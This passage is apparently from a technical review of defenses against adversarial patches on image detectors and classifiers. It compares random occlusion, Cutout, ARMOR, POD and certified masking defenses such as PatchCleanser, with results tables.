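The difference between the second and third rows is the effect of random patches alone. Confidence rose from 0.36 to 0.52 under the transferred patch and from 0.14 to 0.25 under the adaptive one. Average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.92 and from 0.95 to 0.92, respectively, although with 63 test images drops of that size may be due to chance.

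A tester who used only the transferred patch would see the cars' average score rise above the usual threshold of 0.50. But the standard deviation was 0.34, so a large share of the cars probably stayed below the threshold. Under the adaptive patch, the average score is half the threshold.

Simulated weather is the control. It contains no patches, yet it raised confidence under the transferred patch by 0.18, slightly more than the 0.16 from random patches. Under the adaptive patch, weather added only 0.03, while random patches added 0.11. Much of the gain against transferred patches could therefore come from better general training, or from making the detector differ from the attacker's copy. The 0.11 gain is better evidence that random patches themselves help, but it is small.

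Wang and colleagues got a much larger effect by adding black backgrounds, which raised confidence under the adaptive patch from 0.25 to 0.59. But average precision fell sharply, even without a patch, because the detector reported so many cars that were not there. Confidence alone is misleading here, since a detector that reports cars everywhere will also be confident about the real ones. The mixed phase brought average precision back to 0.97 under the adaptive patch, with confidence at 0.62.

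Every row of the table with black backgrounds also has random patches, so the table doesn't show how ARMOR would do without the patches. They might be essential to the 0.62, or they might add no more than the 0.11 that they add on their own. One more training run would settle this.

Wang and colleagues think the combination works because ARMOR restricts the detector to features that describe cars. As support, they measured how many independent ways the detector's internal features vary, and found 1.64 for ARMOR and 1.74 for the undefended detector, with a spread of more than 0.5 in both cases. This is weak evidence because the difference is much smaller than the spread. They also measured only the full method and the undefended detector, so the result doesn't show how much the random patches contributed.

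### Stronger attacks and other scenes

Wang and colleagues also changed the adaptive attack in five ways to see whether ARMOR's 0.62 would hold.

| Change to the attack | Confidence on cars |
|---|---|
| Original adaptive attack | 0.62 |
| A different optimizer | 0.66 |
| Optimize on normal images instead of the mixture | 0.57 |
| Lower the final probability instead of the raw score | 0.57 |
| Lower the average score instead of the highest one | 0.52 |
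| Start from random values instead of the transferred patch | 0.48 |

The strongest version leaves the average just under the threshold. ARMOR still does much better than the fine-tuned detector, which scored 0.14 under the original attack, but a driver who knew the defense could probably hide a car much of the time. Wang and colleagues seem to have tested the changes one at a time, and an attack that combined the four that helped might be stronger.

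The starting point made the biggest difference, as it did in the tests by Metzen and colleagues. Against ARMOR, the transferred patch was a bad starting point, and a tester who used it would have overestimated confidence by 0.14. Pintor and colleagues had suggested that starting from ready-made patches could save an attacker time, which may be true against ordinary models.

A drone video of a crowded car park gave similar results, again with a small dataset of 541 images.

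| Patch on the car | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Random noise | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Transferred | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Adaptive | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

The fine-tuned detector lost almost nothing when the patch contained random noise, although it had been trained without patches. It lost 0.39 to the transferred patch. A patch on the roof therefore does it little harm unless someone optimizes the content. ARMOR did better than it had on the street, and the adaptive patch was hardly more effective than the transferred one.

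Another test in the study used the patch made for YOLOv3 against YOLOv11n, a much smaller detector. With fine-tuning alone, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.55, while with ARMOR it stayed at 0.68. This is the most realistic kind of transfer in the study, because the attacker designed the patch for a different architecture. The ordinary detector was already above the threshold, so a developer may not need a patch defense against a threat this weak.

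On the street images, adaptive patches reduced confidence to between 0.14 and 0.30 for three existing defenses: a method that finds and covers suspicious patches, a method based on JPEG compression, and randomized smoothing. These patches were optimized against the fine-tuned detector without the defense, so a fully adaptive attack could only have made the results worse. Even a patch of random noise reduced confidence to 0.46 with randomized smoothing, so adding noise to the whole image evidently prepares this detector poorly for noisy patches.

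Wang and colleagues left out the results of their unstable adversarial training, so it can't be compared numerically with ARMOR. That comparison would matter most for choosing between random and optimized training patches. Wang and colleagues suspect that adversarial training needs more data than they had, which is plausible, and Li and colleagues did get a version of it to work for a person detector. But one failed attempt, without results that show how it failed, doesn't establish that every form of adversarial patch training fails on 780 images.

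### Patches on paper

A printed patch has to keep working through more kinds of change than a digital one. *AdvScene* (2026) lists printing, camera capture, viewpoint, distance, lighting and sensor noise. Attackers prepare for these changes with random variation and printing penalties like those Woo and Lee used.

A patch that isn't prepared well enough for printing and photographing can fail even without a defense. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digitally made patches printed as stickers lowered the average confidence of two detectors only from 0.96 to 0.88 and from 0.98 to 0.93. Part of the reason is that patches change a lot when they are printed and photographed. For two patches, over 99% of the pixels differed between the digital version and the photographed sticker, some by more than 200 on a scale of 0 to 255.

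A defense tested with those stickers would have looked excellent, but a printed test is informative only if the same sticker fools a model without the defense.

Wang and colleagues' stickers pass this check. The team printed the transferred patch, fixed it to the roof of a real car and filmed it from the original position.

| Scene | Patch | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
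| Side street | None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Side street | Printed, transferred | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Toy cars with motion blur | None | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Toy cars with motion blur | Printed, transferred | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

With the printed patch, the undefended detector's confidence in the car was only 0.01, compared with 0.14 for the digital version. The other two detectors had nearly the same confidence as in the digital test. Wang and colleagues think patches transfer more easily from screen to paper when viewed from above, because nothing blocks the roof and the camera angle hardly changes. Conditions are harder for stickers on street signs or shirts, so this agreement between digital and printed tests may not extend to them.

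For the second scene, Wang and colleagues used three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors, because driving real cars fast in a small street would be dangerous. The patch reduced ARMOR's performance only a little, but even without a patch ARMOR did much worse than the other detectors. They suspect that motion blur does more harm to a detector trained to rely on the car's own appearance. Developers should weigh this drawback, because moving cars are much more common than adversarial stickers.

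The printed tests did not include the adaptive patch. They also did not cover random occlusion without black backgrounds, so the 0.75 is the result for the whole method. Judging by the digital results, random occlusion alone would probably score near 0.5.

Photographs also cover only a few conditions. *AdvScene* proposes building a digital reconstruction of a real place, putting one fixed patch in it, and then varying the viewpoint and other conditions in a controlled way. Testing a defense this way could show whether its gain holds at every distance and angle or comes from a few favourable ones.

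### Learning to find the patch as well

In the infrared study by Strack and colleagues, the method that did so well with ordinary training compute is called patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD). It adds random patches to the training images and trains the detector to find them as an extra "patch" class. Errors on people count nine times as much as errors on patches.

Two versions of the paper give different figures for the same comparison, one from detectors trained for 100 passes over the data and the other from shorter runs. One of the two optimized test patches consists of heated and cooled pads that a person could wear. The other was optimized freely, and its pattern could not be physically reproduced with heat. The table shows how many points of average precision each of the two ingredients added.

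| Ingredient | Freely optimized patch, shorter runs | Freely optimized patch, 100 passes | Heated and cooled pads, shorter runs | Heated and cooled pads, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | +30.2 | +11.2 | +29.6 | +35.0 |
| "Patch" class, added to random patches | +28.1 | +51.0 | +10.6 | +0.2 |

Random patches accounted for most of the gain against the pads in the shorter runs and all of it in the longer ones. Against the freely optimized patch, the extra class accounted for about half of the gain in one version and more than four fifths in the other. Without that class, the detector from the longer runs had an average precision of only 23.6, so random patches alone were not a defense there.

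Strack and colleagues also tried an attack from *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches With Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) that changes the shape and position of the patch for each image. The patches in that paper are pieces of thermal insulation attached to a person so that part of the body looks cold. The test used 97 images with one person each.

| Training | Average precision, shorter runs | Average precision, 100 passes |
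|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.1 | 60.6 |
| Random patches | 93.5 | 83.1 |
| Random patches with "patch" class | 91.3 | 81.1 |
| Optimized patches | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Optimized patches with "patch" class | 90.9 | 73.7 |

Here, training with random patches alone worked as well as training with optimized ones in the shorter runs and came within five points in the longer ones. Adding a "patch" class slightly hurt performance. These results would be expected if the damage comes from where the insulation sits and how much of the body it hides, since the attacker has almost no control over the patch's content.

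The large gain from the "patch" class is harder to explain. Strack and colleagues suggest that having to locate patches helps the detector cope with strong patches it has never seen. The detector has to represent internally that a region is a patch, and it could then learn to keep that region from influencing its decision about the person. When the detector had only a few optimized patches to train on, adding the class mostly made results worse.

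It is unknown whether POD's resistance would hold against an adaptive attack, because the origin of the test patches is unclear and Strack and colleagues describe no attack designed with the "patch" class in mind. The obvious test would be to optimize a new patch against the finished POD detector to lower its confidence score for the person. Until someone runs that test, the safest reading is that POD resists patches made without knowledge of it.

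All of the patches were also digital. Strack and colleagues argue that this makes the test harder than reality, because a real attacker has to deal with light, posture and materials. That is true for any given patch, but it doesn't mean the tested patches were the strongest possible.

### Ready-made patches on ImageNet classifiers

The broadest test of transferred patches on classifiers is ImageNet-Patch. Pintor and colleagues pasted ten patches, each 50 by 50 pixels (about 5% of the image), onto 5,000 test images with random shifts and rotations. They looked closely at 15 of the 127 models they tested, including three trained or designed to be robust to ordinary image changes.

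| Model | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy, patched | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ordinary training | 69.7% | 46.9% | 67% |
| MobileNet, ordinary training | 73.7% | 54.1% | 73% |
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 41.2% | 59% |
| Made less sensitive to small shifts | 56.6% | 19.1% | 34% |
| Trained for robustness to corruptions | 76.9% | 63.2% | 82% |
| Trained for robustness to rotations and shifts | 68.4% | 49.5% | 72% |

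The results are mixed, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that augmentation does not generally improve robustness to patches. The worst of the three models may be a variant of AlexNet, one of the three networks the patches were optimized against, since its accuracy without a patch is almost the same. If so, the patches would have transferred to it unusually easily, which may explain its poor result.

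None of these three models used random occlusion, but the larger set of 127 probably includes some that did something similar. Pintor and colleagues took all the models from two public collections, and *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which describes one of the collections, lists models from the software that Yun and colleagues released for CutMix. The analysis of the 127 models reports broad groups and trends, with no separate figures for CutMix, Cutout or Random Erasing. Anyone with these models could get those figures in an afternoon, since the patches are public and the test needs no optimization.

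In the larger analysis, a model's accuracy on images with random patches was close to a straight-line function of its accuracy on clean images. Models departed further from the line when the patches were optimized. Accuracy with random patches therefore depends mostly on how good a classifier the model is, and a developer learns little from it about resistance to attacks. Two models in the table's wider group, which had trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, kept about 90% of their accuracy, more than any of the augmented models.

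Results with clean photographs may also understate the effect of a transferred patch seen through a real camera. When *The Unseen Adversaries* added Gaussian noise to the patched images, the share that ResNet-50 assigned to the patch's target class rose from 7% to 28%. Noise alone also lowers accuracy, but it would rarely push so many images towards one class, so the noise must have made the patch more effective.

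In the same study, Cutout hardly changed the accuracy of the classifier that detects patches, lowering it by two points on unseen patches and raising it by one point when the images were also noisy. That classifier only decides whether a patch is present, so the result doesn't show whether Cutout helps a model recognize the object next to the patch.

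## Random occlusion combined with masking at test time

Random occlusion fails against optimized patches mainly because the patches contain misleading features that were absent from the training data. A defender can remove these features by blanking out the patch before passing the image to the model. The model then only has to recognize an object with some pixels missing, which Cutout trains it to do.

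In *RADAP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a face recognition network to tell 100 people apart, once normally, once with Cutout and once with FCutout, their own variant that removes irregular shapes instead of rectangles. They attacked each model with patches shaped like glasses, a sticker and a respirator. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, first with the patch visible and then with exactly the patch's area blanked out.

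| Training | No patch | Glasses | Sticker | Respirator | Glasses, blanked | Sticker, blanked | Respirator, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.2 | 83.0 | 62.0 |
| Cutout | 93.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 90.8 | 83.1 |
| FCutout | 94.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 91.4 | 92.6 | 87.5 |

Cutout didn't help when the patch was visible, but it added 24 points for glasses and 21 for the respirator when the patch was masked. A stronger attack couldn't lower the masked results, because no pixel of the patch reaches the network.

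In this test, though, the defender knew exactly where the patch was. In practice the defender has to find it, and an attacker can interfere with the search. Liu and colleagues trained a second network to mark the patch, which worked almost as well as knowing its location. When they optimized the glasses against both networks, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 16.5%. They then divided the image into blocks and covered every block in which the second network had marked enough pixels. This raised accuracy under the adaptive attack to 82.9%, but it does not guarantee robustness against other attacks.

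### How PatchCleanser works

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoid having to search for the patch by trying masks all over the image. Their defense works with any image classifier. They measure it by certified accuracy, the share of test images for which they can prove that the defense gives the correct answer for every patch of a stated size, whatever its content and position. No attack within those limits can reduce accuracy on the test images below this figure.

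The defense needs a set of masks in which every possible patch position lies completely inside at least one mask. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, Xiang and colleagues compute

step between masks: s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up

width of a mask: p + s − 1

Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, give an example with a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 39 by 39 pixel patch (about 3% of the image) and three masks along each side (k = 3). The nine masks are each 100 by 100 pixels, and the step between them is 62 pixels, so they start at pixels 0, 62 and 124 along each side. If the patch's left edge is anywhere from pixel 0 to 61, the patch fits inside the left column of masks. From 62 to 123 it fits inside the middle column, and from 124 to 185 inside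 the right one. The same holds from top to bottom, so at each of the patch's 34,596 possible positions, at least one mask covers it completely.

To classify an image, PatchCleanser proceeds as follows:

1. Put each of the nine masks on the image in turn, and classify the nine results.
2. If all nine labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise find the most common label. Take each mask that led to a different label, leave it in place, and add each of the nine masks as a second one.
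4. If all nine images with two masks get the same label as the image with the first mask alone, return that label.
5. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

Suppose a photo of a dog has a patch that makes the classifier answer "cat". The mask that hides the whole patch gives "dog", one that hides half of it gives "fox", and most of the others give "cat". The procedure then checks "dog" and "fox" by adding a second mask. When the first mask hides the whole patch, the second only removes a bit more of the dog, so the label remains "dog" with all nine second masks. For "fox", one of the nine second masks hides the whole patch and changes the label to "dog", so the procedure rejects "fox".

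### Why agreement on two masks is a proof

Xiang and colleagues certify a test image if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. The order of the masks doesn't affect the image, so nine masks require checking 45 masked images rather than 81.

This check uses only the clean image and requires no attack. When a mask completely covers a patch, the masked attacked image is identical to the masked clean image, so a classifier that is right on the masked clean image is also right on the masked attacked one.

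If an image passes all 45 checks and an attacker then adds any patch of the stated size, the procedure cannot return a wrong label at any of the three points where it can return a label.

- In step 2, all nine labels would have to agree on the wrong answer. But one of the nine masks hides the patch and gives the right answer.
- In step 4, a mask with a wrong label would have to keep that label under all nine second masks. But one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the right answer.
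- In step 5, the most common label would have to be wrong. The mask that hides the patch would then have disagreed with it and gone through steps 3 and 4. All nine of its images with two masks are free of the patch and get the right label, so the procedure would already have returned that label.

The check needs the true label, so a developer can compute certified accuracy on a test set but can't certify a new photo. An image that fails the check may still be safe in practice. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues optimized patches against an undefended vision transformer and reduced its accuracy to 0%. With PatchCleanser added, the model's accuracy against the same patches was 69.9%, and its certified accuracy was 63.6%. Accuracy under the worst possible attack therefore lies between the two.

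### What Cutout adds

The proof does not depend on how the classifier was trained. But an ordinary classifier often fails when two blank squares hide parts of the object, and an image cannot be certified if the classifier fails on even one pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues therefore train with Cutout, placing two blank squares of 128 by 128 pixels at random in each 224 by 224 image.

They compared this with training without Cutout for a ResNet, a vision transformer and ResMLP, all pretrained on ImageNet. ResMLP divides the image into tiles like a transformer but mixes their information with simpler layers. The defense used the default 36 masks. The patch covered 2% of the image on ImageNet, ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) and Flowers-102, and 2.4% on the three sets of small photos, including SVHN (house numbers). The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

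| Dataset | ResNet, no Cutout | ResNet, Cutout | Transformer, no Cutout | Transformer, Cutout | ResMLP, no Cutout | ResMLP, Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.6 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| ImageNette | 88.1 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 91.3 | 95.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 61.0 | 84.8 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 60.3 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.4 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 89.1 | 62.0 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 69.2 | 32.6 | 50.6 |
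| SVHN | 0.9 | 65.3 | 18.4 | 71.7 | 8.8 | 57.0 |

Cutout raised certified accuracy in all 18 comparisons. The ResNet's certified accuracy doubled on CIFAR-10, nearly tripled on CIFAR-100, and rose from almost zero to about two thirds on house numbers. The gain on house numbers was probably so large because one or two masks can easily hide most of a digit, and a network trained only on whole digits can't reliably classify what remains. With the defense running, accuracy on clean images also rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons and fell in one, by 0.2 points, for ResMLP on ImageNet.

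Cutout's gains were small where the network could already cope with missing pixels. On all six datasets, the transformer scored higher than the ResNet without Cutout and gained 4 to 28 points less from it. On ImageNet, Cutout added only 2.7 points to the transformer and 0.7 to ResMLP. Xiang and colleagues partly attribute the small ImageNet gains to the difficulty of training on that dataset.

By contrast, Rao and colleagues' noise-trained model, which used no masks at test time, classified almost no CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, though their patch was larger and their network much smaller.

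### Choosing the masks with the highest loss

A classifier trained with Cutout still fails on some images that a person would find easy. Saha and colleagues noticed that it mislabelled images with two masks even when clearly recognizable parts of the object remained in view. They replaced random masks with the masks that do the most damage, in a method they call Greedy Cutout. With nine masks, it prepares each training image like this:

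1. Try each of the nine masks and keep the one that gives the highest loss.
2. With that mask in place, try each of the other eight and again keep the one that gives the highest loss.
3. Train on the image with both masks and its true label.

This takes 9 + 8 = 17 forward passes, compared with 45 for trying every pair. The main version combines two mask sizes. After finding the worst 100 by 100 mask, it also tries the four 69 by 69 masks that together cover the same area, and trains on the worst pair of each size. That takes 26 forward passes.

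The table compares the ways of choosing training masks for a ResNet. It gives certified accuracy in percent against a 3% patch on ImageNet and a 2.4% patch on the other two datasets.

| Training masks | Extra forward passes per image | ImageNet, 9 masks | ImageNet, 36 masks | CIFAR-10, 36 masks | SVHN, 36 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large squares anywhere, as in PatchCleanser | 0 | 45.8 | 50.9 | 77.8 | 55.5 |
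| Random pairs of the test-time masks | 0 | 45.1 | 50.3 | 77.1 | 56.7 |
| Masks over the most influential region | 4 | 46.9 | 51.1 | 79.6 | 55.8 |
| Greedy search, nine masks | 17 | 51.6 | 55.0 | 84.1 | 64.1 |
| Greedy search, two mask sizes | 26 | 51.2 | 56.6 | 84.3 | 67.5 |
| Full search, nine masks | 45 | 51.6 | 54.9 | 84.0 | 62.6 |

With nine masks on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 45.1% for random masks, 51.2% for greedy search with two sizes, and 51.6% for the full search. The simpler greedy search with 17 passes matched the full search.

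Masking the region that most influenced the prediction gained at most 2.5 points over random masking and lost a point on house numbers. Targeting the network's most important region had also helped little in the first version of Cutout. Saha and colleagues suspect that the masks' long straight edges also affect predictions, an effect that only choosing masks by their loss would capture.

The vision transformer's certified accuracy also rose, from 58.1% to 62.3% with 36 masks and a 3% patch on ImageNet, while its clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0%. Against a 1% patch, which needs smaller masks, certified accuracy rose by only 0.4 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.4, so a developer who expects small patches has little reason to search.

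Random mask placement is less effective than worst-case placement in training, even when the masks are blank, because it lowers the average loss over all mask pairs, while a wrong answer on any one of the 45 pairs prevents an image from being certified. If a classifier failed on 1% of masked images, and the failures were independent, only 64% of images would pass all 45 checks. Real failures cluster on difficult images, so more images would pass in practice.

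On CIFAR-10 with 36 masks, random squares came within seven points of greedy search. The gap was larger for patch content, where random noise was 39 points behind optimized patches at random places in tests by Rao and colleagues. Training has to cover only 45 or 666 masked versions of an image, and random squares come close to many of them.

Searching for worst-case masks also uses up much of the compute that random occlusion saves. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, 17 extra forward passes make training take about 6.7 times as much compute as normal, and the full search over nine masks makes it take 16 times as much. Saha and colleagues limited the total by fine-tuning pretrained models for only ten epochs. They did not test whether random masks would do as well if given the same compute through longer training, which would be a fairer comparison for a developer with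 limited compute.

### The size and shape of the training masks

Results from Saha and colleagues suggest how large the masks for random occlusion should be when there isn't enough compute to search for masks. They trained one ResNet on random pairs of the 100 by 100 masks and another on random pairs of the 69 by 69 masks. On CIFAR-10, training with the larger masks gave a certified accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 65.5% for the smaller ones, when the defense used nine large masks. With 36 small masks, the figures were 77.4% and 73.8%. Training squares should therefore be at least as large as the masks used at test time, and probably larger. The Cutout square that gives the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which covers a quarter of the image, is not necessarily the best one for this defense.

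The shape of the training occlusions matters when the test-time mask follows the outline of the patch, as in Liu and colleagues' face recognition system. Their FCutout draws a new irregular shape for every training image. It starts from random values for a range of spatial frequencies, weakens the high frequencies, and converts the result into an image of smooth light and dark areas. A brightness threshold turns this into a mask that covers a random share of the training image.

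With the exact patch area blanked out, FCutout beat Cutout by 2.7 points for glasses, 1.7 for stickers and 4.4 for respirators. The gain was largest, at 7 points, for patches with irregular shapes drawn the same way as the training masks. Once the system covered whole blocks, Cutout was slightly ahead for glasses (85.1% to 84.7%), but FCutout still led by 1 to 5 points on the other patch types. Irregular training shapes have no obvious advantage with PatchCleanser, whose masks are squares. Liu and colleagues did not test FCutout with it.

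### Certified defenses of 2025 and 2026

Newer certified defenses still use Cutout. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replace PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one. They arrange the masks so that every patch position lies inside k different masks, then classify each masked image once. If the labels disagree and one class appears exactly k times, the defense returns that class. The number of predictions grows linearly with the number of masks instead of quadratically. They fine-tune all their classifiers with Cutout, as PatchCleanser does, and report certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

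An attacker could try to defeat the counting rule by making a wrong class appear exactly k times too, since they influence the label of every image in which some of the patch is still visible. PatchCleanser's second round is meant to distinguish these wrong labels from the right one.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, using 36 masks against a patch that covers 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, the defense certified only 1.7% of images for a small network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50, because the digits are in the center of the sign, where a mask can hide them. A single mask near the border gave the small network an error of about 3%, but any of the four central masks raised it to between 50% and 59%. None of the 651 speed limit signs in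 the test could be certified, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

They then trained on random pairs of the defense's own masks and, half the time, drew one mask from the central part of the image. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for the ResNet-50. Favouring the centre is a simple substitute for searching by loss. It needs no extra forward passes, but the developer must know in advance where the important details are.

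Saxena and colleagues compared their method only with normal training, not with ordinary Cutout. They trained each model once and tested on 2,000 images. PatchCleanser uses Cutout by default, and Cutout produced similar gains on house numbers, so plain random squares might account for most of the improvement.

Their results without the defense also show how much masking at test time matters. They attacked each classifier with patches optimized over 100 steps at one random location. Training with masks alone lowered the small network's accuracy under this attack from 76.1% to 70.0%, but raised the ResNet-50's from 76.6% to 80.7%. Inside PatchCleanser, training with masks helped both networks, by 8 and 11 points.

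### What the guarantee requires

The proof holds only for patches that fit inside a mask, so the developer has to assume a maximum patch size. Overestimating the size lowers certified accuracy somewhat, but the guarantee fails if the patch is larger than assumed. Xiang and colleagues tested their transformer on ImageNet with large patches. Certified accuracy was 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the image, 46.1% for 64 by 64 pixels (8%) and 20.5% for 112 by 112 pixels (25%).

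A patch's shape also affects how well masking works. A long, thin sticker can have a small area and still extend beyond a square mask. Xiang and colleagues needed masks of six shapes to cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the image's pixels, and certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images fell from 68.2% to 49.8%. In face recognition tests by Liu and colleagues, PatchCleanser kept an accuracy of 63.2% against stickers but only 5.2% against glasses and 0.4% against respirators, which are large or oddly shaped.

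The standard guarantee also assumes a single patch. For two patches, the defense has to try pairs of masks in each round, and the certificate requires the model to classify the image correctly under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that means 66,711 masked images, compared with 666 for one patch. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images was 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, and 63.2% against one patch that covered 2%.

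Masking at test time also moves compute from training to inference. On one graphics card, a vision transformer took 17 milliseconds per image by itself and about 670 with PatchCleanser and 36 masks. Using four masks reduced this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues describe a faster second round of masking that keeps the certified accuracy and loses a little clean accuracy. For video, they suggest running the defense on only some frames.

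With the settings that Rao and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, adversarial patch training adds 12.5 times the compute of normal training, or about 375 million forward passes. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs at least 35 extra passes for every image it classifies. If both used the same network, these extra passes would roughly equal the passes saved by skipping adversarial training after about 11 million images, which a camera recording 30 frames per second produces in four days.
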